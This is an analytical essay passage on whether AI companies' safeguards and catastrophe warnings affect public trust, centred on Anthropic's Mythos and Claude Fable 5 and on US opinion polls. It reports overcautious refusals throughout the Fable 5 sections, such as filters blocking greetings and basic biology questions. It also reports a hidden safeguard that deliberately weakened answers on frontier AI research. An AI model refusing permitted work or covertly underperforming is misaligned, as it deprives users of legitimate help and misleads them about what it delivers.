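Clark and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it describes had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organizations and more than 40 smaller groups so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

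Two months later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters added. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accuses the company of repeating the 2019 routine of "Scare, hype, release." He points out that some of the people who signed the GPT-2 announcement now work at Anthropic, that the company's valuation leapt after the Mythos announcement, and that the world has not ended. Fortune (2026) reports that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

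The release did not contradict the earlier warning, though its timing is a fair reason for suspicion. In April Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. In June it restricted the version without cybersecurity filters to approved partners. The absence of a disaster does not prove much either, because the public never got the unfiltered model. This is another case of the prevention paradox, in which Anthropic's warning can be neither confirmed nor refuted.

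Unlike the GPT-2 announcement, the Mythos claims were about abilities that outsiders could test. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best earlier model. The first two results come from Britain's AI Security Institute and the other two from Anthropic.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 16 | 22 |
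| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Known flaws reproduced in the CyberGym test | 66.6% | 83.1% |

The institute also found that Mythos Preview completed 73% of its expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. But AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* leaves open whether the model could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version the institute tested in May took over the network in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved.

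Skeptics had a stronger case about Mythos's ability to find flaws than about its ability to exploit them. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws, some decades old. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false positives in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

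Using public evidence, the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into working attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organizations reported in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities were not just hype.

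Some skeptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests, and that no disaster had followed. This is a better argument than Marcus's because it is based on a case where a company released a similar model, much as Y2K skeptics point to countries that made few repairs. But the models were less alike than they seemed. Some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and some of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the two.

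Security experts mostly took a middle position. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that Mythos was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity, called the announcement a "PR success, if nothing else", and said many colleagues thought the model was about what they had expected. Nobody has measured whether these arguments changed the public's willingness to believe Anthropic's next warning.

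### How many false alarms are too many

Kevin Roose, the columnist who spoke of a crying wolf problem, said at a conference in late 2024 that people were starting to discount predictions of catastrophe "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A forum essay in early 2025 examined whether anyone had made such predictions. It reviewed several published accusations of failed predictions and found that none cited a specific forecast that had turned out false. A public request for examples on Twitter also produced none.

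A few cases come close to being large warnings that were followed by no disaster. One policy group proposed strict rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a threshold so low that companies had already released models above it. One protest group reportedly called for deleting all models above the same threshold because any of them might cause extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. One commenter, a researcher, complained that a popular account had made a laboratory result sound like an AI caught trying to escape in the wild, though another commenter thought the post was a fair summary.

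The search was limited, as its author admits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with the author. But accusers had every reason to produce a good example, so their failure to do so is some evidence against the accusation. The essay also explains that so many people think the predictions exist because critics often treat a call for regulation as a forecast of what will happen without it, and count warnings as failed before the date has come. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, so nobody can fairly call that forecast false until 2043.

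The drawback of that defense is that a warning with no date, which can't fail, also can't earn trust by succeeding. Listeners have to take it on faith for as long as it stands. The author accepts a deadline instead, and thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity emerges within ten years. The essay also doesn't refute Roose, who was describing how people react, because listeners can lose patience with a tone of alarm even if nobody made a prediction they could check.

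The philosopher Katja Grace defends false alarms as such. Roulston and Smith valued the flock at ten times the effort of saving it, but Grace supposes a loss a hundred times as bad as a needless alarm, which justifies up to 99 false alarms for each real wolf. On this view, people should judge a lookout by a long record of scored predictions. If they judge by a single miss, fear of embarrassment keeps people quiet about serious but unlikely dangers.

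One reply is that the neighbors have to run to the field too. Suppose a wolf would do them only ten times as much harm as a wasted trip. Then they should come only if the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which means fewer than nine false alarms for each real one. A shepherd who calls at every 2% chance is acting sensibly by the first calculation, but the neighbors will soon stop coming, even on the night when the shepherd is nearly certain. Calling less often would help, and so would a separate signal for nights when a wolf is likely.

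With AI, the two ratios may still differ, even though the neighbors would die too. People who warn of extinction and people who hear the warning may disagree about how serious the losses from a response would be. A pause in AI development could deprive a patient of a treatment or a worker of a job, while a researcher who already wants the pause may hardly count those losses. The two groups may also disagree about how much future generations matter. One commenter on the 2025 essay found that many people were willing to accept a 10% chance of extinction for the benefits of superintelligence, and thought this irrational. Another thought it could be a real difference in values, in which case people who ignore a warning of a 10% risk may still believe it.

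### When the alarm pays

Both calculations assume that the shepherd loses something by raising an alarm. If each alarm also brings fame, investment or favorable laws, the shepherd may gain by calling even when there is no wolf. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" over Mythos, according to Entrepreneur. The term usually means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control. Martin's milder point was that organizations across the security industry rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

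Kayser-Bril (2026) gives the fullest version of the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk about the end of civilization, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and the companies seem like the only people able to control what they have built. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a halt to work on more powerful language models, but none of them stopped. That September the president of the European Commission repeated a warning of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the same speech praised voluntary rules that the industry had helped design. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the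 European Union's AI law.

The executives' failure to stop is the strongest part of this case. Someone who believed in the danger might keep going for fear that a less careful rival would win, but that is a very convenient excuse, and the public can't easily tell whether the executives who give it are sincere. The argument about European law is weaker, because politicians had other reasons to soften the law, such as fear of falling behind the United States and China.

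Kayser-Bril also observes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. This makes the AI companies' behavior look odd and suggests that frightening people about one's own product is not an obvious way to sell it. The 2025 essay makes a similar point about Thomas Edison, who staged public electrocutions of animals to frighten people about alternating current, which his rival sold. Edison insisted that his own system was safe.

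A warning can also be true when the people giving it benefit from it. Anthropic had plenty to gain from the Mythos announcement, but the British tests still showed a real advance. Many people who warn of extinction have no AI product to sell. Kayser-Bril's complaint about attention could still be right, since a true warning about the future can distract politicians from harm happening now.

Bangerter and colleagues distinguish trust in an institution's competence from trust in its motives. An AI company can ease doubts about its competence by making accurate predictions, but these do little to persuade someone who thinks it warns of danger for profit, since that person can accept every test result and still regard the warning as marketing. Outside testing helps more, because the listener no longer has to trust the company. But outsiders can't yet test a forecast that superintelligence will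 escape human control the way they can test whether a current model breaks into a network.

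## The broad safeguards on Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Claude Fable 5 comes closest to a natural test of whether overcautious refusals weaken trust in warnings of AI catastrophe, because its filters blocked trivial questions and Anthropic defended them by citing the risk of catastrophe. The strictest biology filter was active for only about six weeks, since a government order took the model offline for most of June, but it drew many complaints. Most of the critics on record called the filters clumsy or the company self-serving, and few said the danger was unreal. No poll appears to have measured whether the refusals changed what anyone believes about AI catastrophe.

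### The launch

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organizations. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

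That figure includes justified blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals and got no immediate answer (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*).

Anthropic set the biology filter to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Its older filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. The company now doubted that this was enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research, and partly because the models had become useful for scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed software built for proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained them for the task.

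The protein question was one of many harmless requests that set off the filters. Claburn reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz found the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk. Other users complained that the filters blocked requests for help with a security architect's résumé or with software for managing non-research laboratories. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one where he typed only "hello!"

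A greeting contains no biology, so something else connected with the account presumably triggered the classifier, though Famulare reported that no files were in view. He could not fix the problem by rephrasing. He had in effect lost the use of the model, which is more serious than a single block that a user can laugh off. He also works on the kind of danger the filter was meant to prevent.

The filters also hindered outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. These problems weakened independent testing, which was one of Anthropic's best answers to the charge of hype.

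### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic had also added a safeguard that would take effect without notifying users. It disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

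Researchers found the passage within hours and were furious. Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible by sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did in biology. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from the company's developer account explaining the trade-off. Adversaries can see which requests a visible safeguard blocks, so it has to withstand repeated probing and takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible meant accepting a broader filter, and the company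 warned users that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether.

A developer may have to choose between openly irritating many people and misleading a few. The Fable 5 episode is evidence against Yitz's advice to prefer restrictions that users don't notice. The hidden safeguard affected a tiny share of traffic but drew the harshest criticism of the launch. It resembled the vague partial answers that participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred to open refusals, but in this case people found out. Many of the angriest critics had probably only read about the policy and never received a weakened answer.

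Anthropic's reasons for this safeguard had less to do with mass death than its reasons for the biology filter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company cited its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude and which it described as standard in the industry. It also cited national security, for example the risk of foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their chips. Even if both reasons are sound, the first protects Anthropic's business.

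### Offline in June, stricter in July

On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either version of the model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

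Claude Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the work in Amazon's report was routine defensive security, which several weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier to block that work, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The same post calls the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose a "safety margin". The post also defends the margin because a person who gets slightly past the filter's boundary usually reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and expected users to find this frustrating.

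A programmer who triggered the new filter with a harmless request in July could hardly have known who was responsible. Anthropic regarded the whole category of requests as low-risk and had tightened the filter while trying to get a government order lifted. Most users would probably put this down to "AI safety", though that describes what happened poorly.

The order also worked against the impression left by the silly refusals. Someone who decided on June 10 that the filters were absurdly strict learned two days later that the government considered the model too risky for foreigners to use. Not everyone took the order as proof of danger. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, called it a case study in "regulation-by-vibes". But any effect of the refusals on public belief is now hard to separate from the effect of the shutdown.

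### The August update and trusted access

On August 7 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff rewrote the rules used to teach the classifier what to block, spelled out harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and trained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help with biology lessons. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5.

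Most of the biology requests Anthropic had blocked were fine to answer by its own later standard. Anthropic doesn't dispute this, but says that misuse of such a model could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to delay its release for weeks or months while improving the filter. Programmers and lawyers got Fable 5 earlier as a result, while biologists had to put up with the refusals.

This defense is reasonable, but it makes the refusals evidence of impatience as well as fear. Anthropic wanted a filter because it feared bioweapons, but the filter could not distinguish a biology lesson from a weapons program because the company wanted to release the model early. Critics who see the protein refusal as a product of excessive fear overlook the early release. A company with the same fear and more patience could have released the same model in August with far fewer ridiculous refusals, though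 it would have lost two months of sales and its users would have gone two months without a very good model.

For requests that remain blocked, Anthropic offers trusted access, which means checking the person instead of judging each request. Mythos 5 already worked this way for security organizations. At launch, Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program that offers professionals several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. A question about growing a virus may be too risky to answer for an anonymous user but safe to answer for someone whose employer and project Anthropic has checked.

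Trusted access should help most with the experts, whom the filters affect most. It does little for a student with a question about protein, who won't apply to a verification program to ask it. It also lets a private company decide which scientists get the best tools. Goldman reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, wrote during the June dispute that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity".

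### What the critics objected to

People blocked by the filters mostly complained about the filters themselves. Famulare and others filed bug reports, which are requests to fix a product rather than judgments about biosecurity. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The newsletter *Five Things* also describes running into the biology filter, and jokes about "Biologist erasure!" after Fable 5 refused to recognize a colleague, Stephen D. Turner, as a person. It still takes the model's biological abilities seriously and worries that filters can't be the only protection. Without better classifiers, it says, "everyone will just switch to less annoying models and nobody is better off". This concern about losing customers to other models assumes the danger is real.

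Some complaints were moral as well as practical. The developer Salvatore Sanfilippo, quoted by Reece (2026), called it "deeply wrong" to restrict harmless research on language models and to run filters so sensitive that they often block medical questions. He objected partly because Anthropic had itself benefited from other people's open research.

Critics accused Anthropic of self-interest mainly over the hidden safeguard. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He called this the opposite of the safe path. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the company "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Both accused Anthropic of failing at safety, which suggests that they take safety seriously. Goldman adds that the critics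 included safety experts who usually side with the company.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, came closest to making the claim about refusals. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that labs hype AI safety to excuse monopolistic behavior. Defenders of the claim describe the same effect, in which a lab's conduct makes people doubt its safety warnings. But Ball was writing about a secret restriction on competitors. A visible refusal to explain protein gives Anthropic no advantage over anyone, so it is much weaker evidence that safety is a cover for monopoly. Ball was also predicting how an argument would fare, and nobody has measured whether he was right.

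The clearest example of someone calling the danger itself unproven is *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, published by Cremieux. The biologist describes Anthropic's concerns as "more theological than empirical" and accuses the company of fearmongering. Alongside this disbelief in a catastrophic risk, the biologist lists the blocking of "even the simplest biological questions" among the company's failings.

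The essay's case depends little on the refusals, however. The biologist mainly argues that biology advances through slow experiments, so greater intelligence alone won't produce sudden new weapons. The biologist also examined a public benchmark that Anthropic had released for biological data analysis and found what looked like elementary errors, such as a question about a human organ whose data came from mouse genes. The company's tests of biological risk are private, and the biologist reasons that they may be just as careless. A user might also conclude from the protein refusal that the company isn't competent enough for its warnings to be trusted, but the benchmark is much better evidence for that. A bad filter can result from haste, but errors in a biology benchmark suggest that the company may not be able to measure the biological danger it warns about.

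*Five Things* summarizes evidence on the other side from the system card. General biologists working with Mythos 5 matched specialists, and did in 16 hours analysis that Anthropic estimated would take 72.5 working days. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called that judgment "much less clear" than for any earlier model. These are the company's own tests, which is what the anonymous biologist objects to.

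Claburn interviewed the founder of Abliteration.ai, a business that strips safety restrictions from AI models. The founder saw some fearmongering and marketing hype from the big labs but, despite his commercial reason to dismiss the filters, thought there were legitimate concerns about how people use frontier models.

Journalists and bloggers picked out these reactions, so counting them would prove little. They do show that several people despised the filter without dismissing the threat.

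### Evidence of misuse in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, provided evidence of a kind that the June critics had not seen. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, the company's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military research institute was to carry out the work. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The remaining cases concerned venoms and toxins, and in one the researcher told Claude to keep the agents' identity vague in official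 progress reports.

The people involved hid their identities or locations, but Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversary states found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

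The feared misuse was real in the sense that scientists doing dangerous research wanted to use Claude and hid who they were to get access. The anonymous biologist's essay didn't allow for that much. But the cases don't show that anyone was close to a weapon, and Anthropic itself says they don't show that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. None of them involved Fable 5 or a Mythos-class model. Outsiders can't check the cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so even readers who distrust the company have to take its word.

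The cases support a strict filter more than they support the June filter. They concern virology, toxins and the design of molecules, the subjects Fable 5 still blocked after the August update. Nothing in them resembles a question about protein or a greeting from a disease modeler. They also suggest that filters do some good. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the bird flu researcher's work, so the researcher could get help only from the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that most of that help was clerical. In the two cases on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most requests through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons.

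Anthropic concludes that no classifier can determine a scientist's intentions, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. Vetting users will be hard. The researcher in the bird flu case worked at a credible institution, so checking credentials alone might not have stopped the work.

### Polls and online attention

Most of the public was not following the episode. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, while the model was offline. About half had heard of Claude. Among people who had heard of at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the past 30 days, and far fewer can have encountered a Fable 5 refusal, since the model had been available for only three days. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether the model was safe, 56% of respondents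 said they did not know enough about the situation, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

In that dispute, the government treated the model as more dangerous than Anthropic did. People who distrusted Anthropic could therefore just as easily conclude that the company was too relaxed about the danger as that the danger was exaggerated. The rest of the survey fits this reading. Only 9% thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies mainly want to benefit themselves. Yet 87% were at least somewhat concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons.

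Adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to have used Claude in the past month (13% versus 4%) and less likely to be very concerned about AI-assisted weapons (34% versus 59%). This pattern fits the claim about refusals, but Fable 5's filters can't have caused a gap that wide in three days, and younger people differ from older ones in many ways besides their use of chatbots.

Data on company reputation don't help either. Anthropic ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands in a poll Axios (2026) published three weeks before the launch. That would be a good baseline, but nobody repeated the poll in July. Compare the Cloud's *Claude Fable 5 led AI model conversations on X in Q2 2026* reports a spike in discussion of the model in June but links it to the government's order and the shutdown, so most people who heard about Fable 5 that month may have heard of it as the model the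 government had stopped.

In August, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he doubted that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of public distrust (quoted in Willison, 2026). He blamed a suspicion of companies, governments and technology that goes back decades. He argued that promising AI will cure cancer no longer persuades anyone, and that people will be convinced only when AI has cured it. Amodei has an obvious interest in concluding that the warnings are not to blame. But if he is right about the remedy, a filter that keeps biologists from using the company's best model delays the achievements that would earn trust, apart from any effect it has on the credibility of warnings.

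### Why the episode is a poor experiment

The people who complained were mostly researchers, developers and writers, many of whom had argued about Anthropic for years, so they are unlikely to form their opinion of AI risk from a refusal. An immunologist's reaction to a flagged word is a poor guide to how a parent asking about a child's rash would react to a refusal.

Nobody could compare people who met the refusals with similar people who didn't, and too much else happened at once to tell why someone might have thought less of Anthropic by the end of June. Anthropic was preparing to go public and was fighting the Defense Department, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Shortly after the launch, Amodei published an essay that compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons and called for regulation. The hidden safeguard, the new rule on keeping data and the export order all followed within four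 days of the release.

The August update was easier to study because biology blocks fell sharply at once, with no announced change to the coding filters. A survey could have asked people who use Claude for biology, and people who use it only for other work, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, first in July and again in late August. If refusals had been adding to disbelief, the first group's estimates should have risen relative to the second group's. No such survey appears to exist, and Anthropic is probably the only organization that could easily run one, since it can identify the users its filters blocked.

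## What surveys show about belief in AI catastrophe warnings

If overcautious refusals lead people to discount warnings of AI catastrophe, opinion polls should show that belief in the danger fell as chatbots spread, and that it is lower among people who encounter more refusals. Pollsters don't seem to ask how many refusals people have encountered, so testing the second prediction requires a rough substitute, such as how often people use AI.

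In American polls, worry about AI ending humanity was about as common in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, and in a 2023 survey it was more common among frequent users of AI than among people who had never used it. These results fit neither prediction, though the polls are too crude to rule out a small effect. They show more clearly that most Americans who distrust the leaders of AI companies also want those companies to meet independent safety standards.

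### How many people say they are worried

The share of Americans who take the danger seriously depends heavily on what they are asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 45% were very or somewhat concerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

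One person could give all three answers, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, can be very concerned and still think it unlikely. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, and excluding them raises the concerned share to about 54%. Quinnipiac's poll followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Asking people how concerned they are also suggests to them that there is something to be concerned about, so the higher figures probably include many people who had hardly thought about extinction before being asked.

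Other polls from September 2026 also found majorities. Common Dreams reported one in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

Some widely quoted figures don't measure belief in catastrophe warnings. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast in a late September poll by the Associated Press-NORC (AP-NORC) polling center. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. But people can want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. A Minnesota truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, was most worried that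 self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question is closer to Coxon's warning, though people can want human control without expecting to lose it.

### The trend since 2023

To show a trend reliably, the same pollster must ask the same question repeatedly, and few such series on AI exist, as Our World in Data (2026) points out. The most useful one here is YouGov's question about the end of the human race, which it asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two from 2025.

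| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first half of this series fits the claim about refusals, since concern fell by ten points in 20 months while chatbots were becoming familiar. But the April 2023 poll came soon after Musk and other executives had called for a halt to work on more powerful models, so the starting point may have been unusually high. Concern then rose again as use kept growing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. In YouGov's surveys, the share using AI at least weekly rose from 32%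 in June 2025 to 37% the following spring.

Polls on AI in general also show no sign that people are becoming less worried. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew reports that this share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has barely changed since, although it is still rising among adults under 30. In another report, Pew found that about one in four adults were using chatbots every day by June 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults in the Gallup survey believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

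These trends are evidence against a large effect of refusals, but a small one could easily go undetected. When two polls each question about 1,100 people, chance could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 5.4 points. If one adult in five had met needless refusals between the two polls and nothing else had changed, concern in that group would have to fall by about 27 points to lower the national figure by 5.4. A 10-point fall in that group would be a serious loss of credibility, but it would lower the national figure by only 2 points.

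New models, AI incidents and public warnings also appeared during this period, and could have raised concern while refusals lowered it. A flat trend therefore doesn't rule out harm from refusals.

### A new gap between liberals and conservatives

The increase in concern about AI ending humanity was entirely among liberals. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

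Much of this partisan gap may be recent. In October 2025, a Clearer Thinking study of 403 people found no significant relationship between political alignment and overall concern about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending humanity. In a YouGov (2026) and *Economist* poll from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. When AP-NORC asked a similar question in September, the figures were 76% and 54%. The two pollsters use different wording and methods, so the gap may not have widened quite as much as these figures suggest. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, found another wide gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

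Refusals are a poor explanation for this split, because Fable 5's biology filter blocked questions about protein regardless of how the user voted. But people often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from politicians they support, and President Trump publicly opposed slowing AI development, citing competition with China.

Conservatives' concern was almost the same as in 2023, even after the Gemini affair and two years of argument over what "safety" means. AP-NORC also found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Still, the polls can't rule out that conservatives would have become more worried along with everyone else if they hadn't resented "woke" chatbots.

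### People who use AI more

In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If overcautious refusals weakened trust in catastrophe warnings, we would expect the opposite, because people who use chatbots more should meet more refusals.

Chatbots were still new then, and frequent users were mostly enthusiasts who also read a lot about AI. Their reading could explain their concern and could have outweighed any effect of refusals. Similarly, in the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents.

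People with technical jobs are also likely to have had many requests refused, since filters often catch questions about computer security. In a 2026 survey, YouGov asked about the danger of "a technology", not specifically AI, ending the human race. Of people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. They make up only about 15% of a typical sample, so a real difference of several points in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

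More recent surveys that compare people by how often they use AI ask about the effects of AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19. It classed people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it at least once but no more than a few times.

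| Opinion | Did not use AI | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a negative impact on children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| AI will have a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will have a negative impact on privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
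| Government has regulated AI too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Heavy users had a much better opinion of AI overall, but they were just as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as people who had not used it. So regular use doesn't seem to make people dismiss every danger. The survey didn't ask about extinction, and heavy users might have been less worried about it than non-users or equally worried.

Even if heavy users were less worried about catastrophe, that would not show that refusals were responsible, because people who are already worried may choose to use AI less. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried people and 50% of the others become heavy users. The heavy users would include 100 worried people and 250 unworried ones, so 29% of them would be worried, compared with 62% of everyone else (400 of 650). The two groups would differ by 33 points even though using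 AI had not changed anyone's mind.

Using chatbots could also reduce worry for reasons unrelated to refusals. A person who gets help from a chatbot every day may come to like it, or may see it make so many silly mistakes that an AI takeover seems far-fetched.

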